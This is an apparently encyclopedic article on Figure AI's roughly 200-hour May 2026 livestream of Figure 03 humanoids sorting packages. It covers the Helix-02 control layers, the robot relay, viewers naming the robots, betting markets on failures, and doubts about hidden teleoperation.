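# Figure AI's May 2026 livestream of humanoid robots sorting packages, and its audience

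## The company, its robots and the challenge of 12 May 2026

On 13 May 2026 the American robotics company Figure AI began a livestream from its headquarters in San Jose, California, of humanoid robots picking up packages and laying them barcode down on a conveyor belt. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours, the length of an ordinary working shift, but the livestream ran for about 200 hours. Viewers named the robots Bob, Frank and Gary. According to Figure, the robots worked autonomously, with no person steering them. The livestream grew out of an argument on the social network X the day before about what a humanoid robot must be able to do before it is of much use.

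### Figure AI and the Figure 03

Brett Adcock founded Figure AI in 2022 and is its chief executive. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) describes him as a serial founder rather than a roboticist by training, whose earlier companies include the recruitment marketplace Vettery and the air-taxi maker Archer Aviation. In September 2025 Figure (2025) announced that investors led by Parkway Venture Capital had committed more than $1 billion, at a valuation of $39 billion. The company had no shortage of spare robots by the time of the broadcast. Glitchwire's *Figure's F03 Humanoids Run 24 Hours Without a Failure* (2026) reports that it had by then delivered more than 350 of its third-generation machines, and that its factory had gone from making one a day to one an hour.

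That third-generation robot is the Figure 03, which the company introduced in October 2025. According to nextpit's *Figure 03*, it stands 1.68 metres tall, weighs around 60 kilograms, can carry up to 20 kilograms and runs for up to five hours on a charge. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* puts the battery life at about four hours. With either battery life, a full eight-hour shift at one workplace requires pauses for charging or a second robot to fill in. The robot recharges through coils in its feet while standing on a wireless pad, and Figure has said that this allows "near-continuous operation" as long as the work leaves time to step onto the pad.

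The hands and cameras matter most for sorting packages. Each hand has five fingers and a camera in the palm, so the robot can still see an object when its arm or the object blocks the head cameras. Sensors in the fingertips register forces as small as three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip. Figure says the sensors are meant to let the control software distinguish a firm grip from one that is about to slip. Each main camera delivers twice as many frames per second as the previous model's, with a quarter of the delay and a field of view 60 percent wider. Figure also redesigned the joint motors to move up to twice as fast, and it named quicker picking and placing as the main gain.

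### How Helix-02 turns images into movement

Figure says its Helix-02 software controlled every movement on the broadcast. Helix-02 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network system that takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces movements. The first Helix, from February 2025, controlled only the upper body. Helix-02, from January 2026, also controls the legs and balance.

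Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January, describes three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, handles the scene and the instruction. In the first Helix, according to Figure's *Helix*, this layer was a vision-language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), already trained on images and text from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it took in a camera image, the position of the robot's wrists and fingers and a command in words, and compressed what mattered for the task into a single list of numbers called a latent vector. The January post calls System 2 slow but gives no rate. Gadget Review's *Robots Complete First 8-Hour Shifts Without Human Oversight* lists 7–9 times a second for Helix 02 too, but that number may carry over from the earlier version.

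System 1 turns this vector into motion. It also receives images from the head and palm cameras, signals from the fingertips and the current position of every joint. It uses these inputs to calculate, 200 times a second, where each joint should move next, from the legs to the individual fingers. In the first Helix, it used the newest available vector without waiting for System 2, so it could correct a grasp several times before System 2 had finished processing the next image.

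System 0, the layer Figure added in January, carries out those targets while keeping the robot upright. Reaching out with a parcel shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its arm can reach. System 0 is a small network of ten million parameters that reads joint states and body motion and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. In the roughly three seconds a person needs to handle one package, System 1 would set new joint targets about 600 times, System 0 would send about 3,000 motor commands, and System 2, at its 2025 rate, would refresh its vector between 21 and 27 times.

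The layers learned from different material. For System 0, Figure adapted more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to the robot's joints. It then trained the network to reproduce those movements in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, varying the conditions between them so that the result would work on real robots. The company says the trained network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. This training did not involve packages. The two upper layers determine what to do with a parcel, and the published figures for their training date from 2025. Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely. A separate model processed each clip and generated an instruction that would have produced the action shown. Although human operators supplied these examples, Figure claimed that none took part in the sorting in May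 2026.

The phrase "runs onboard", which came up constantly around the broadcast, means that the computing happens on the robot itself. In the first Helix, each robot carried two low-power graphics processors, one for System 2 and one for System 1, so it did not have to send images to a data centre and wait for commands. Figure says the current system also handles perception, movement and reasoning on board and in real time. A robot built like this keeps working when the network drops, and it avoids the delay of a round trip to a server. The Figure 03 still has a wireless link, which can send data at ten gigabits a second and which the company uses to collect material for further training. Viewers had to rely on Figure's word that the computing happened on board, because a video cannot show this.

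### Package sorting in 2025

Figure had been working on this job for more than a year. A week after presenting the first Helix, it showed robots moving packages from one conveyor belt to another and turning each so that a scanner could read the label. The job is harder than it looks because the robots must handle both rigid boxes and plastic mailers that crumple, the belt keeps moving, and the label may be on any side. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reported that eight hours of carefully chosen human demonstrations were enough to train the robot. A model trained on curated demonstrations handled packages 40 percent faster than one trained on a larger, unfiltered set.

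According to the same post, Helix plans its motions in short stretches, and Figure could compress a planned stretch and play it back faster than the human demonstrator had moved. This worked up to a speed-up of about 50 percent. Beyond that, the movements became too imprecise, operators had to reset the system repeatedly, and the system handled fewer packages.

In June 2025, Figure's *Scaling Helix* reported an average of 4.05 seconds per package, down from about five, with the label correctly placed about 95 percent of the time, up from about 70. The robot was still the older Figure 02. Part of the gain came from more data. As Figure went from 10 hours of demonstrations to 60, the average time fell from 6.84 seconds to 4.31 and the share of correct labels rose from 88.2 to 94.4 percent. The rest came from changes to System 1. Figure gave it a short visual memory, because without one the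 robot turned over bags it had already turned. It also added a record of the robot's own recent positions, which reduced long idle pauses, and a measure of the force its hands applied. The paper's summary gives accuracy as about 95 percent, but its detailed results for the version that reached 4.05 seconds report only that accuracy stayed above 92 percent.

Figure also published a longer recording, and on 7 June 2025 it invited people on X to watch "60 minutes of uninterrupted logistics work", in a post that the newsletter Superintelligence (2025) reproduced. At 4.05 seconds per package, an hour comes to nearly 900 packages. If 5 percent of the labels faced the wrong way, that would be about 45 packages.

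A clean eight-hour shift is stronger evidence of reliability than a clean hour. If stoppages come at random at some average rate, the chance of seeing none drops below 5 percent once the expected number passes three. One clean hour is therefore good evidence only against a robot that stops more often than every 20 minutes on average. A clean eight-hour shift extends that limit to one stoppage every two hours and 40 minutes. The shift also outlasts the battery, so it tests the charging arrangements as well as the hands. A company can publish the best of several recorded attempts, but that is much harder to do with a live broadcast announced in advance.

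### The exchange on X

Scott Walter co-founded the simulation company Deneb Robotics in 1985 and has spent his career in industrial automation. On 12 May 2026 he argued on X that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could complete a full eight-hour shift without human help. RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* calls this a widely held view. According to Glitchwire, Walter also required the robot to match human speed.

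The conditions are demanding because each rules out an easy way to meet the others. Without the speed requirement, a robot could complete a faultless shift at a third of a worker's pace, and the warehouse would need three robots, and the floor space for them, to replace one person. Without the eight-hour requirement, ten good minutes on film would be enough. The ban on help matters most because it determines whether the robot saves any labour. If a robot gets stuck every 20 minutes, somebody has to stay close enough to free it, and the employer pays that person for the whole shift whether the interruptions total five minutes or fifty. In Figure's own experiment of February 2025, pushing speed past a certain point produced more stoppages, which shows why a company has to meet the conditions together.

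The line is arguably too sharp. One attendant might profitably look after 20 robots that each need a minute of help now and then, and a slow machine can be useful for work that is dangerous or hard to staff. Walter spoke of limited utility, though, which leaves room for such cases. The 20-robot arrangement also depends on how often each robot needs help, which short demonstrations cannot establish. It is harder to decide what the test should count. People take breaks during a shift, and a robot with a four- or five-hour battery must stop or hand over to another. Whether a relay of robots at one belt satisfies a demand that "humanoids" work a full shift depends on whether the buyer is paying for a machine or a staffed position, and a warehouse is probably paying for the position. RoboHorizon pointed out before the broadcast that Figure would need a way to swap batteries or charge them quickly.

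Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." The claim went well beyond what the company had published. Its longest published sorting run was the hour-long one from June 2025, at a pace about a third slower than the three seconds that Glitchwire gives as the human average. Figure had also reported a 20-hour run at a BMW car plant, with little detail about how autonomous the robots were. Adcock may well have been describing normal practice at the company, because Figure had replaced the robot and much of the software after June 2025, but nobody outside could check.

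The next reply told Adcock to prove it. "Texting the film crew, livestream tomorrow," he wrote. Such short notice makes it unlikely that Figure built the sorting station for the occasion and gives some support to the claim of daily practice, though the company still chose the task, the packages and the place.

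## The first day: what the broadcast showed and why it went on

Figure began streaming the next morning, on X and YouTube simultaneously (Ticong, *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, 2026). In his opening post, Adcock promised "a team of humanoid robots running a full 8-hr shift" and matching human performance (reproduced in The Machine Herald, *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages*, 2026). His word "team" made clear before the start that several robots would share the shift.

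Some of the best evidence of the first day comes from people who had the stream open while they worked. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, Timm (2026) wrote to a robotics mailing list four times in the first 48 hours. The first message included a screenshot with the time 10:17 a.m. in its file name. In the last, sent at 9:27 a.m. California time on Friday, Timm wrote that the run was approaching 48 hours. The run therefore started between about 9:30 and 10:15 on Wednesday morning, and the planned eight hours ended towards 6 p.m.

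### The station and the picture

The sorting station stood on Figure's own premises. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, retelling a Business Insider report, places it at the San Jose headquarters. But The Machine Herald cites another outlet that put it in nearby Sunnyvale, and *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, calls Figure a Sunnyvale company. No report placed the station in a customer's warehouse, and Figure named no customer, so no delivery depended on the result.

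The camera showed a single workplace, where one robot stood at the conveyor belt while two more waited on chargers behind it. Figure overlaid the picture with a clock showing the running time and a counter of packages handled, as El Output's *Humanoid robots working live 24 hours a day on warehouse tasks* describes. Very little else happened, and Timm, who found the stream fascinating to have on in the background, warned the list not to expect anything spectacular.

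The belt appears to have been a loop. Timm assumed on the first afternoon that the conveyor was returning the packages to the start. According to Humanoid Guide, the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the same packages came round repeatedly, and regarded the exercise as a test of reliability rather than of realistic warehouse output. The counter therefore recorded placements rather than distinct packages. A package that went round 50 times added 50, and the stock of parcels may have been small. The robot still had to do the whole job each time, because a parcel can come back lying on any side. But a fixed stock presents little that is new after the first hours, while a real depot keeps receiving parcels that its robots have never handled.

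### One package, about three seconds

The robot began each cycle by turning to its left, where the packages lay, and finding a barcode with its cameras. It picked the package up, turned it until the barcode faced down, laid it on the belt and went back for the next. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*, the robot took light, plastic-wrapped items in one hand and larger boxes in both, and leaned its upper body forward to reach packages far away.

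The barcode had to face down for the next step on the line. In *Coupang Part-Time Jobs May All Disappear* (2026), the Korean newspaper The Financial News inferred from the picture that a device at the end of the belt read the codes from below. Timm also assumed there was a scanner there. A fixed scanner reads only the side facing it, so the robot has to locate the barcode but not necessarily read it, and the scanner identifies the package. In a working warehouse, a package with its label on top or on one side would probably go past unread, and someone would have to handle it manually.

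The packages were small rigid boxes and soft bags. A flat bag has two faces, so a label on top needs only one flip. A box has six, and a label on one of the four upright sides needs a quarter turn in the right direction. This may be why Timm judged the handling of soft packages almost perfect on the first afternoon but saw many boxes go by with the label facing sideways. Bags can also crease across the barcode. dev.ua reported that the robot in Figure's hour-long video of June 2025 could smooth out a package to make the code easier to read.

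### How one robot replaced another

One robot could not fill the shift alone because it runs for only four to five hours on a charge. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* explains that the battery is built into the robot's torso, and on the broadcast Figure swapped the whole robot rather than the battery. According to Adcock's account in The Star, a robot running low automatically signals for a replacement, then walks off to charge wirelessly while the other takes over. Fox News reports that a robot with a hardware or software problem can also leave for maintenance, and another takes its place. For lesser trouble, such as getting stuck, Figure relied on the automatic reset.

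Two robots can keep one belt going if charging takes no longer than working. With three, each can spend twice as long charging as working. If two are enough, the third is a reserve in case one breaks down.

Accounts differ on how long each robot worked at a stretch. Adcock spoke of four-hour battery cycles. Timm reported a swap every hour, and suspected that the battery lasted only that long under this load or that the robot needed to cool down. The Financial News wrote that the robot Gary worked for about eight hours before Frank took over, which is longer than either published battery life. The Asia Business Daily also reported that three robots worked eight hours each, which makes sense as a daily total if they split 24 hours evenly. Timm was describing the stream as it ran, so the hourly swaps are probably right for the first afternoon, though his message covers less than five hours of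 the run. Hourly swaps are also compatible with a four-hour battery if Figure swapped robots early to keep some charge in reserve.

The relay affects how to interpret the claim of "zero failures" that Adcock soon began to make. Figure's announcements treated a failure as an event that stopped the work. A robot that walked off with a fault and was replaced within moments would presumably not have counted, and viewers could have mistaken its departure for a trip to the charger. On the afternoon of 14 May, Figure took Frank out and brought in a fourth robot, Rose, whose arrival *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) also mentions. Timm could find no explanation for the change. The record of zero failures is therefore stronger evidence about a station with several robots than about any one of them. A warehouse that used such a relay would also have to pay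 for the robots that were charging.

A fixed machine running on mains power would not need handovers. Messerschmidt (2026) forwarded Timm's messages to the HomeBrew Robotics Club, where one member objected that the station looked permanent and that a humanoid was no real help there. The member proposed fixing cameras overhead and mounting robot torsos on both sides of the belt, which would need no batteries and give almost twice the output. Another member replied that the stream was only a repeatability test, and that a humanoid is useful because it can walk to the next place in the line, where there is no dedicated machinery and the temporary worker has called in sick. The first day offered little evidence that the robots could move between jobs in this way, since they walked only between the belt and the area behind it.

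### Eight hours, then 24, then no fixed end

After eight hours, the counter was above 10,000 and, by Adcock's account, nothing had stopped the work. According to El Output, Adcock announced on the stream that the run would continue to 24 hours. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* also reported a plan for 24 hours, but heise online gives 20 as the intermediate target. On 14 May Adcock posted that "Day 2" was live and that the robots were "running 24/7". He gave no finishing time. Once the run had passed 24 hours, he wrote on X, "After zero failures yesterday, we decided to keep going," and called the result "uncharted territory".

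Adcock did not expect the record to last. Glitchwire quotes him as saying that there had been no failure yet, but "statistically we probably will at some point". That was a reasonable expectation. If a station breaks down at random, once every 24 hours on average, it has about a 72 percent chance of running for eight hours without a breakdown, 37 percent for 24 hours and 14 percent for 48. Each extension therefore put the clean record at greater risk, but also made it better evidence of reliability. A clean 24 hours is strong evidence that a station does not stop more than once every eight hours on average, compared with once every 2.7 hours for a clean eight-hour shift. Figure risked fairly little by continuing, because it had already met its announced goal and an overnight breakdown would not have changed that.

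Readings from the counter show the pace through the night. El Output noted the count at eight hours and at about 14, and Ticong noted it when the run had passed 17. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock notes humanoid robots have sorted over 28000 packages continuously* reports the last reading, from a post Adcock wrote two hours before the 24-hour mark.

| Running time | Packages | Average time per package | Reported by |
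|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | over 10,000 | about 2.9 seconds | El Output |
| about 14 hours | nearly 18,000 | about 2.8 seconds | El Output |
| over 17 hours | over 22,000 | about 2.8 seconds | Ticong |
| about 22 hours | over 28,000 | about 2.8 seconds | Traders Union |

Several outlets, including Jungco, reported 28,000 packages for the full 24 hours. That count probably comes from earlier in the broadcast, since at the same pace the counter would have reached roughly 30,500 by the 24-hour mark, and Humanoid Guide reports that Adcock spoke of more than 30,000 on Thursday morning.

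These averages include every handover and reset, yet they are still slightly under the three seconds that Adcock gave as the human pace. They also make it unlikely that viewers missed a long interruption overnight. At 2.8 seconds per package, an hour's stop would have reduced the count by almost 1,300, enough to show even in rounded figures. The counter was Figure's own and, as Ticong pointed out, no independent body had audited the run. But anyone watching could count along for a few minutes, and Timm's impression on the first day was that the counter was, if anything, too low. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the counter was linked to the scanner and so missed packages lying the wrong way up.

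On the first afternoon Timm suspected that the broadcast might not be live, which the live clock and rising counter could not rule out. Timm wrote that it would have been sensible for Figure to record the shift beforehand, "just to make sure there were no surprises". By 8:11 the next morning, with the run nearing 24 hours, Timm was ready to withdraw the comment. The length alone is only moderate evidence that the broadcast was live, since a company able to record eight good hours might manage 24. In the same message, Timm mentioned that the robots now wore tags with names that viewers had given them during the stream. The tags are stronger evidence, because Figure could not have filmed them before the broadcast began.

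## How viewers named the robots and talked to them

According to Fox News and Glitchwire, viewers began calling the robots Bob, Frank and Gary online, and Figure added the name tags afterwards. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*, which retells a report by Interesting Engineering, gives the same sequence. These accounts may all be based on the same few posts. None of them reproduces the first comment or identifies its writer, so it is unclear why viewers settled on these three names. They are plain men's names, and Fox News wrote that they made the robots sound like "the guys working the late shift".

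### When the tags appeared

Two Korean newspapers published the earliest reports of the name tags, but they probably misread part of what they saw. Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* reports that Gary worked for about seven hours and 44 minutes, placed about 10,000 packages and walked off to charge while Frank took over. The Financial News printed screenshots of what seems to be the same handover, with captions that describe both name tags. A single shift of that length for Gary conflicts with the hourly swaps reported on Timm's mailing list and with the robots' battery life.

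The newspapers seem to have credited Gary with the running time and total for the whole station, which Figure showed on a clock and a counter over the video. That would resolve the conflict. Prices on the betting site Polymarket indicate that the counter stood between 10,250 and 10,500 after eight hours. At that pace, it would have shown about 10,000 after seven hours and 44 minutes.

If so, the handover took place between about 5:15 and 6 p.m. in California on Wednesday, 13 May, and the robots had their tags before the planned eight hours were over. Timm first mentioned the tags at 8:11 the next morning, writing that the CEO had "slapped name tags on them". This is consistent with the earlier time, because Timm's previous message, sent shortly after 2 p.m. on Wednesday, described the station in some detail without mentioning tags. Figure probably attached them later that afternoon.

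Bob's name may have caught on last. The Financial News and Benzinga's *Live Streaming Robots*, which dates from after the 20-hour mark, mention only Gary and Frank. Timm had read those two robots' tags by Thursday morning but missed Bob's. However, Timm later wrote that Bob had been "tagged in on day 1", and people who left Bob out may have looked while he was charging.

The names began as a joke among viewers and became part of the company's publicity in less than a day. Adcock was using all three by Thursday morning. Traders Union attributes the names to a post he wrote two hours before the 24-hour mark, which would have been at about the time of Timm's message. His "Day 2" announcement the same day invited people to watch "humanoid robots Bob, Frank, and Gary".

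### Rose, Jim and the return of Frank

According to Timm, Rose took Frank's place on Thursday afternoon. Jungco later described Rose as joining the other three. The two accounts are consistent if Figure kept three robots at the station at a time and had now used four in all. On Friday morning, Timm listed Gary, Bob and Rose. Asia Business Daily, writing after the 35-hour mark, lists tags for all four.

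A fifth name, Jim, appears in The Rundown Robotics' *Figure’s humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing*, a newsletter from shortly after the run passed 110 hours, so Jim arrived sometime between Friday morning and the night of Sunday, 17 May. The newsletter calls all five names nicknames but doesn't say who chose the later ones. heise online says viewers chose those too, but it counts only three robots in the whole run and calls them Bob, Jim and Rose.

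Frank's removal explains part of that list, but Frank came back. Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* describes Frank at the belt after the stream had been running for more than a week, which must have been during the last day and a half of the run. heise online's three names are therefore probably the tags its reporter happened to see, and at least five robots took part.

The robots look alike, so viewers needed the tags to tell whether the robot at the belt was the one they had seen earlier. Notebookcheck pointed to the tags as the visible sign that Figure was rotating its machines, and Timm used them to notice that Frank had gone. The names gave regular viewers a rough way to tell which robot had not returned after a handover, provided that Figure left each tag on the same machine, which viewers could not verify.

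The names also led people to credit one robot with the work of several. Glitchwire quotes one viewer who wrote, "Frank the tank, 10k packages!" The counter showed the total for all the robots since the morning. A robot placed about 1,300 packages an hour, so Frank would have needed nearly eight hours at the belt to reach 10,000. The count passed 10,000 at about the time Frank took over from Gary. The Korean newspapers credited Gary with the same total.

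### What viewers told the robots

People in the live chat also addressed the robots directly. *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, quotes viewers who told the robots to "take a cigarette break", to "reconsider your life choices" and, in one case, to "eat the rich", a slogan aimed at the wealthy. The first remark treats the robot as a human worker who needs a break, and the slogan asks it to oppose people like its owners.

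The review calls the chat "a case study in anthropomorphism", or treating a thing as if it had human character, feelings or intentions. It argues that when a robot has a human shape and does repetitive labour, people quickly turn to the moral and political language of work and judge the robot's errors harshly. The review's other examples include a humanoid that flew as a passenger on Southwest Airlines and another that a Buddhist community in Seoul initiated as an honorary monk. In the review's reading, people interpret each robot through the role it appears to fill.

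Three quoted comments are weak evidence of how people in general react, because a writer choosing from a busy chat will pick the funny ones. We also can't learn much about what people believe from their jokes. The remark about the cigarette, for example, only works as a joke for someone who knows that the robot cannot smoke.

Messages from outside the chat support the first half of the argument better. In his first message, sent on Wednesday morning before anyone had reported a name, Timm wrote "He's fast" and admired "his hands". Two hours later Thomas Messerschmidt replied to him with a line from Marvin, the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who is vastly intelligent and gets no satisfaction from his work. The robots' human form and dull task were apparently enough to start people talking this way. Once the tags were on, Timm's updates began to sound like news of colleagues,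 with Gary "still going strong", Bob "holding his own" and Rose "doing just fine".

During the relay, the robots coordinated visually through head nods, according to Benzinga. The nod may have been a signal for the other robot's cameras, but to viewers it would look much like a greeting at a change of shift.

Only some viewers judged the robots' errors harshly. Asia Business Daily quotes a viewer who concluded that "human hands are still better" for now, and IEEE RAS mentions numerous comments accusing Figure of secret remote control. Others were more forgiving. After seeing several boxes go down the wrong way, Messerschmidt wrote that "you learn by making mistakes", as one might say of a trainee. When a robot froze and needed a reset, viewers in Korea said it was having a meltdown. The Financial News saw the occasional mistake as another way the robot resembled a person. Seeing the robot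 as a worker apparently could make people more patient with it as well as more critical.

Names and stories may matter most to people who are already inclined to sympathise. In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to hit a small robotic toy with a mallet and measured how long they hesitated. Some participants first received a story that presented the robot as a character. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated more, and the link was stronger when the robot had a story.

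The experiment is only loosely comparable to the stream. The researchers supplied the story and asked people to do something unpleasant to a robot in front of them, whereas Figure's viewers made up the names themselves and could not touch the robots. They had also chosen to watch, and those who already felt some warmth towards the robots would have been more likely to name them. The experiment makes it plausible that the tags deepened some viewers' attachment, but it cannot explain why the naming began.

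Attachment was only one reason to keep watching. The Rundown Robotics describes people "rooting for" the robots, but it also compares the stream to ASMR, quiet, repetitive videos that many people use to relax. Notebookcheck attributes the appeal to the monotony itself, broken by small delays while the robot located a barcode. Someone watching for that reason might not have cared which robot was at the belt.

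### Fears for jobs

Many viewers thought more about their own working conditions than about the robots'. One wrote "Guys, we're cooked" under the YouTube stream, and The Financial News opened its report with that comment. The newspaper found similar jokes about humanity being doomed all over Korean message boards, along with complaints that the robot was creepy because it moved so much like a person.

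Korean commenters were unusually specific about which work they expected to disappear. They named part-time parcel sorting, which people in South Korea associate with the warehouses of the online retailer Coupang. One viewer quoted by Asia Business Daily felt they were "witnessing the disappearance of warehouse part-time jobs", and another expected to lose their own job within a few years. A third predicted that a logistics centre would soon need only one person. That prediction is close to Walter's question of how much human help a humanoid needs. Viewers could not see how many Figure employees stood by off camera.

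Some viewers had drawn this conclusion within two days, but the comments don't measure how common the fear was, because both newspapers chose which ones to quote. Asia Business Daily described the audience as divided.

### Bets on the counter

Some viewers bet on the robots through Polymarket, where traders buy shares that pay one dollar if an outcome happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a chance of about 30 percent. Polymarket Explorer's *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robot?* records 115 traders and a volume of $47,000 for a first-day bet on the package count. Other bets were tiny. Polymarket Explorer lists 25 traders and $602 for a bet on whether the robots would fail within eight hours, in which one trader repeatedly paid 30 cents a share for "yes".

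Bets on the package count give a more exact figure for the first day than the news reports do. Prices settled at 100 percent for at least 10,250 packages before the eight-hour mark and at zero for 10,500, so the robots averaged between 2.74 and 2.81 seconds per package. Polymarket also took bets on Figure's 17 May contest between the robots and an intern, and ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that many people were confident the robots would win.

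The most heavily traded of the listed bets, with a volume of $117,000, was on whether the robots would run for at least 200 hours without failure. The bet required a definition of failure that outsiders could check, and the one it used was stricter than Figure's. It counted as a failure any time the counter stopped rising for two minutes, whatever the cause.

On that definition, traders concluded that the clean run had ended early. Final prices implied a zero percent chance that it had reached 200 hours and a 100 percent chance that it had lasted between 100 and 200. Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026) shows that the price fell from near 69 cents a day earlier to one cent by 11:04 p.m. California time on 17 May, about 109 hours into the run. Almost all of the fall came within the last hour.

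Orrery does not explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that the counter stopped for two minutes that evening and traders noticed. The bet's listed closing date was about a day before the run could have reached 200 hours, but that does not account for such a sudden drop because traders could have seen the date all along. A later and much smaller bet, on whether the robots would avoid another such pause in the count until the evening of 21 May, stood at 80 percent in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Figure's F.03 Robots Run Without Failure Through May 21*.

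Figure kept reporting zero failures, which could still be true by its own standard despite a two-minute gap. At their usual pace, the robots would have missed about 43 packages in that time, far too few to show in the totals Adcock posted. If a robot froze, reset itself and resumed work, Figure could count that as a recovery, but under the bettors' rules it ended the run.

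## Doubts about remote control, and the errors viewers could see

When a robot froze at the belt and then went back to work, viewers could not tell whether it had recovered by itself or someone had helped it. IEEE RAS noted that many commenters suspected help, and The Rundown Robotics traces the speculation to viewers seeing robots pause and touch their heads.

### Why people suspected a hidden operator

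TechRadar reports that one of Figure's robots apparently raised a hand to its head during the first shift. The gesture looks suspicious because in teleoperation, the operator often wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's hand movements. If the operator reaches up to straighten the headset, the robot raises a hand to its own head.

*Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a similar incident five months before the livestream. At an event in Miami, one of Tesla's Optimus humanoids knocked over some of the water bottles it was handing out, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. The cause is unknown, but some people online thought the robot was copying a remote operator taking off a headset. Tesla had used remote operators before. At its robotaxi event in October 2024, Optimus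 robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. The company did not advertise that people were controlling some of them, though at least one robot said a human was assisting it.

Figure had people who could sort parcels through a robot. Its teleoperators had supplied training examples for Helix, and in February 2025 the company described working closely with them to make their handling of packages more uniform. Figure also had a motive to use them, since Adcock had promised, with a day's notice, that the robots would work a full shift autonomously in public.

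A single hidden operator could have watched the station and taken over for a few seconds only when a robot got stuck. Even that would have broken Walter's ban on human help. This version of the suspicion is the hardest to refute because such brief help would hardly affect the pace. With one 20-second rescue an hour, the station would lose only about seven packages out of nearly 1,300.

Outsiders had questioned Adcock's descriptions of Figure's work before. In February 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for the carmaker BMW. In an article Fortune published that April, a BMW spokesperson said that only one Figure robot worked at the South Carolina plant at any given time. Until sometime in March, it had only practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours. It then moved into live production, still as a single robot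 with a single task.

Temkin (2025) reports in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions* that Figure objected strongly to the coverage and that Adcock publicly threatened to sue one publication. At a conference that June, an interviewer asked him whether the BMW arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value. Adcock talked about the technical benefit of having robots on a factory floor and gave no specifics.

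The BMW dispute concerned the size of the deployment, not remote control, and BMW never denied that the partnership was real. The dispute is a reason to read Adcock's wording closely, but it is not evidence that he would stage days of work. It is more useful as a comparison, because Fortune could check his account with BMW, whereas the livestream had no customer to ask.

### Adcock's reply

Adcock denied the accusation on Bloomberg Television on Friday 15 May, about 50 hours into the run. "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this," he said in the interview, which The Star carried. He also said that no remote human was involved, which would rule out occasional help as well as full-time control. He said the hand gestures were part of the job, because the robot moved its left hand up and out of the way when it turned left to fetch packages.

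Adcock had already given an explanation for some of the pauses. In a post quoted by Glitchwire, he wrote that Helix-02 starts an automatic reset if a robot gets stuck or "the AI policy goes out of distribution". The policy is the trained network that chooses the robot's movements, and it goes out of distribution when a situation is unlike its training examples, such as a parcel wedged at an odd angle. He told viewers they would occasionally see this happen, but did not explain how the software detects such situations.

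His explanation of the hand movement is less clear. Adcock first said that the robot "sometimes" raised its hand on the turn, then said that viewers would see this "every single time". The robot turned left for every package, nearly 1,300 times an hour, so a gesture it made on every turn could hardly have seemed like a strange one-off. Both accounts could be right if the hand usually rose a little and occasionally reached the head. Adcock and the suspicious viewers may also have had different moments in mind. The reports of the head touch don't give its time in the stream, so this is difficult to check.

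### What the gestures, pauses and pace suggest

Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* describes the repeated hand movement as more meaningful than a general claim of autonomy. The repetition counts against the theory that a remote operator was straightening a headset, since nobody does that every three seconds. But an operator could learn to lift an arm out of the way on each turn, so the repetition doesn't show who or what controlled the arm.

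The network may also have copied the gesture from a person. In June 2025 Figure reported that the robot had learned to smooth plastic mailers from human demonstrations rather than explicit programming. If an operator touched a headset during a recorded demonstration, the robot could have learned that too. This is speculation, and Figure's filtering of slow and failed demonstrations would have removed some of these gestures. Still, because the network learned its movements from human operators, a humanlike gesture is weak evidence that someone was controlling the robot remotely.

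The robots' pauses are consistent with both autonomous operation and remote control. Figure's 2025 post describes earlier versions of the software that often stalled because they had no way to measure how long they had been in the same state. The pauses in May 2026 could have been caused by a remnant of that fault, an automatic reset, a slow search for a barcode, or an operator taking over.

The robots' pace is better evidence, at least against full-time remote control. In Figure's tests of February 2025, the sped-up robot worked faster than the people who had demonstrated the job. The robot was then taking about five seconds per package, so the demonstrators presumably took longer. To match the livestream's 2.8 seconds, operators would have had to work nearly twice as fast as that, all night. Faster motors in the newer robot and fresh operators every hour or two might have made this possible,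 but it would have been very difficult.

The mistakes also look more like a network's than a person's. A person who saw one of the sideways labels Timm noticed would usually turn the box again, although an operator hurrying to keep pace might not.

TechRadar's reporter was not convinced by the headset theory, and the pace and pattern of errors support that judgement. The reporter's remark that Figure "has no reason to lie" is too generous, because the company's valuation rested largely on the prospect of autonomous robots. But faking autonomy would have been very risky, since round-the-clock remote control would have required a whole team of operators, any of whom could later have talked. Occasional remote help would have needed far fewer people to keep quiet, and the pace and errors provide little evidence either way about that possibility.

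### What a live picture leaves open

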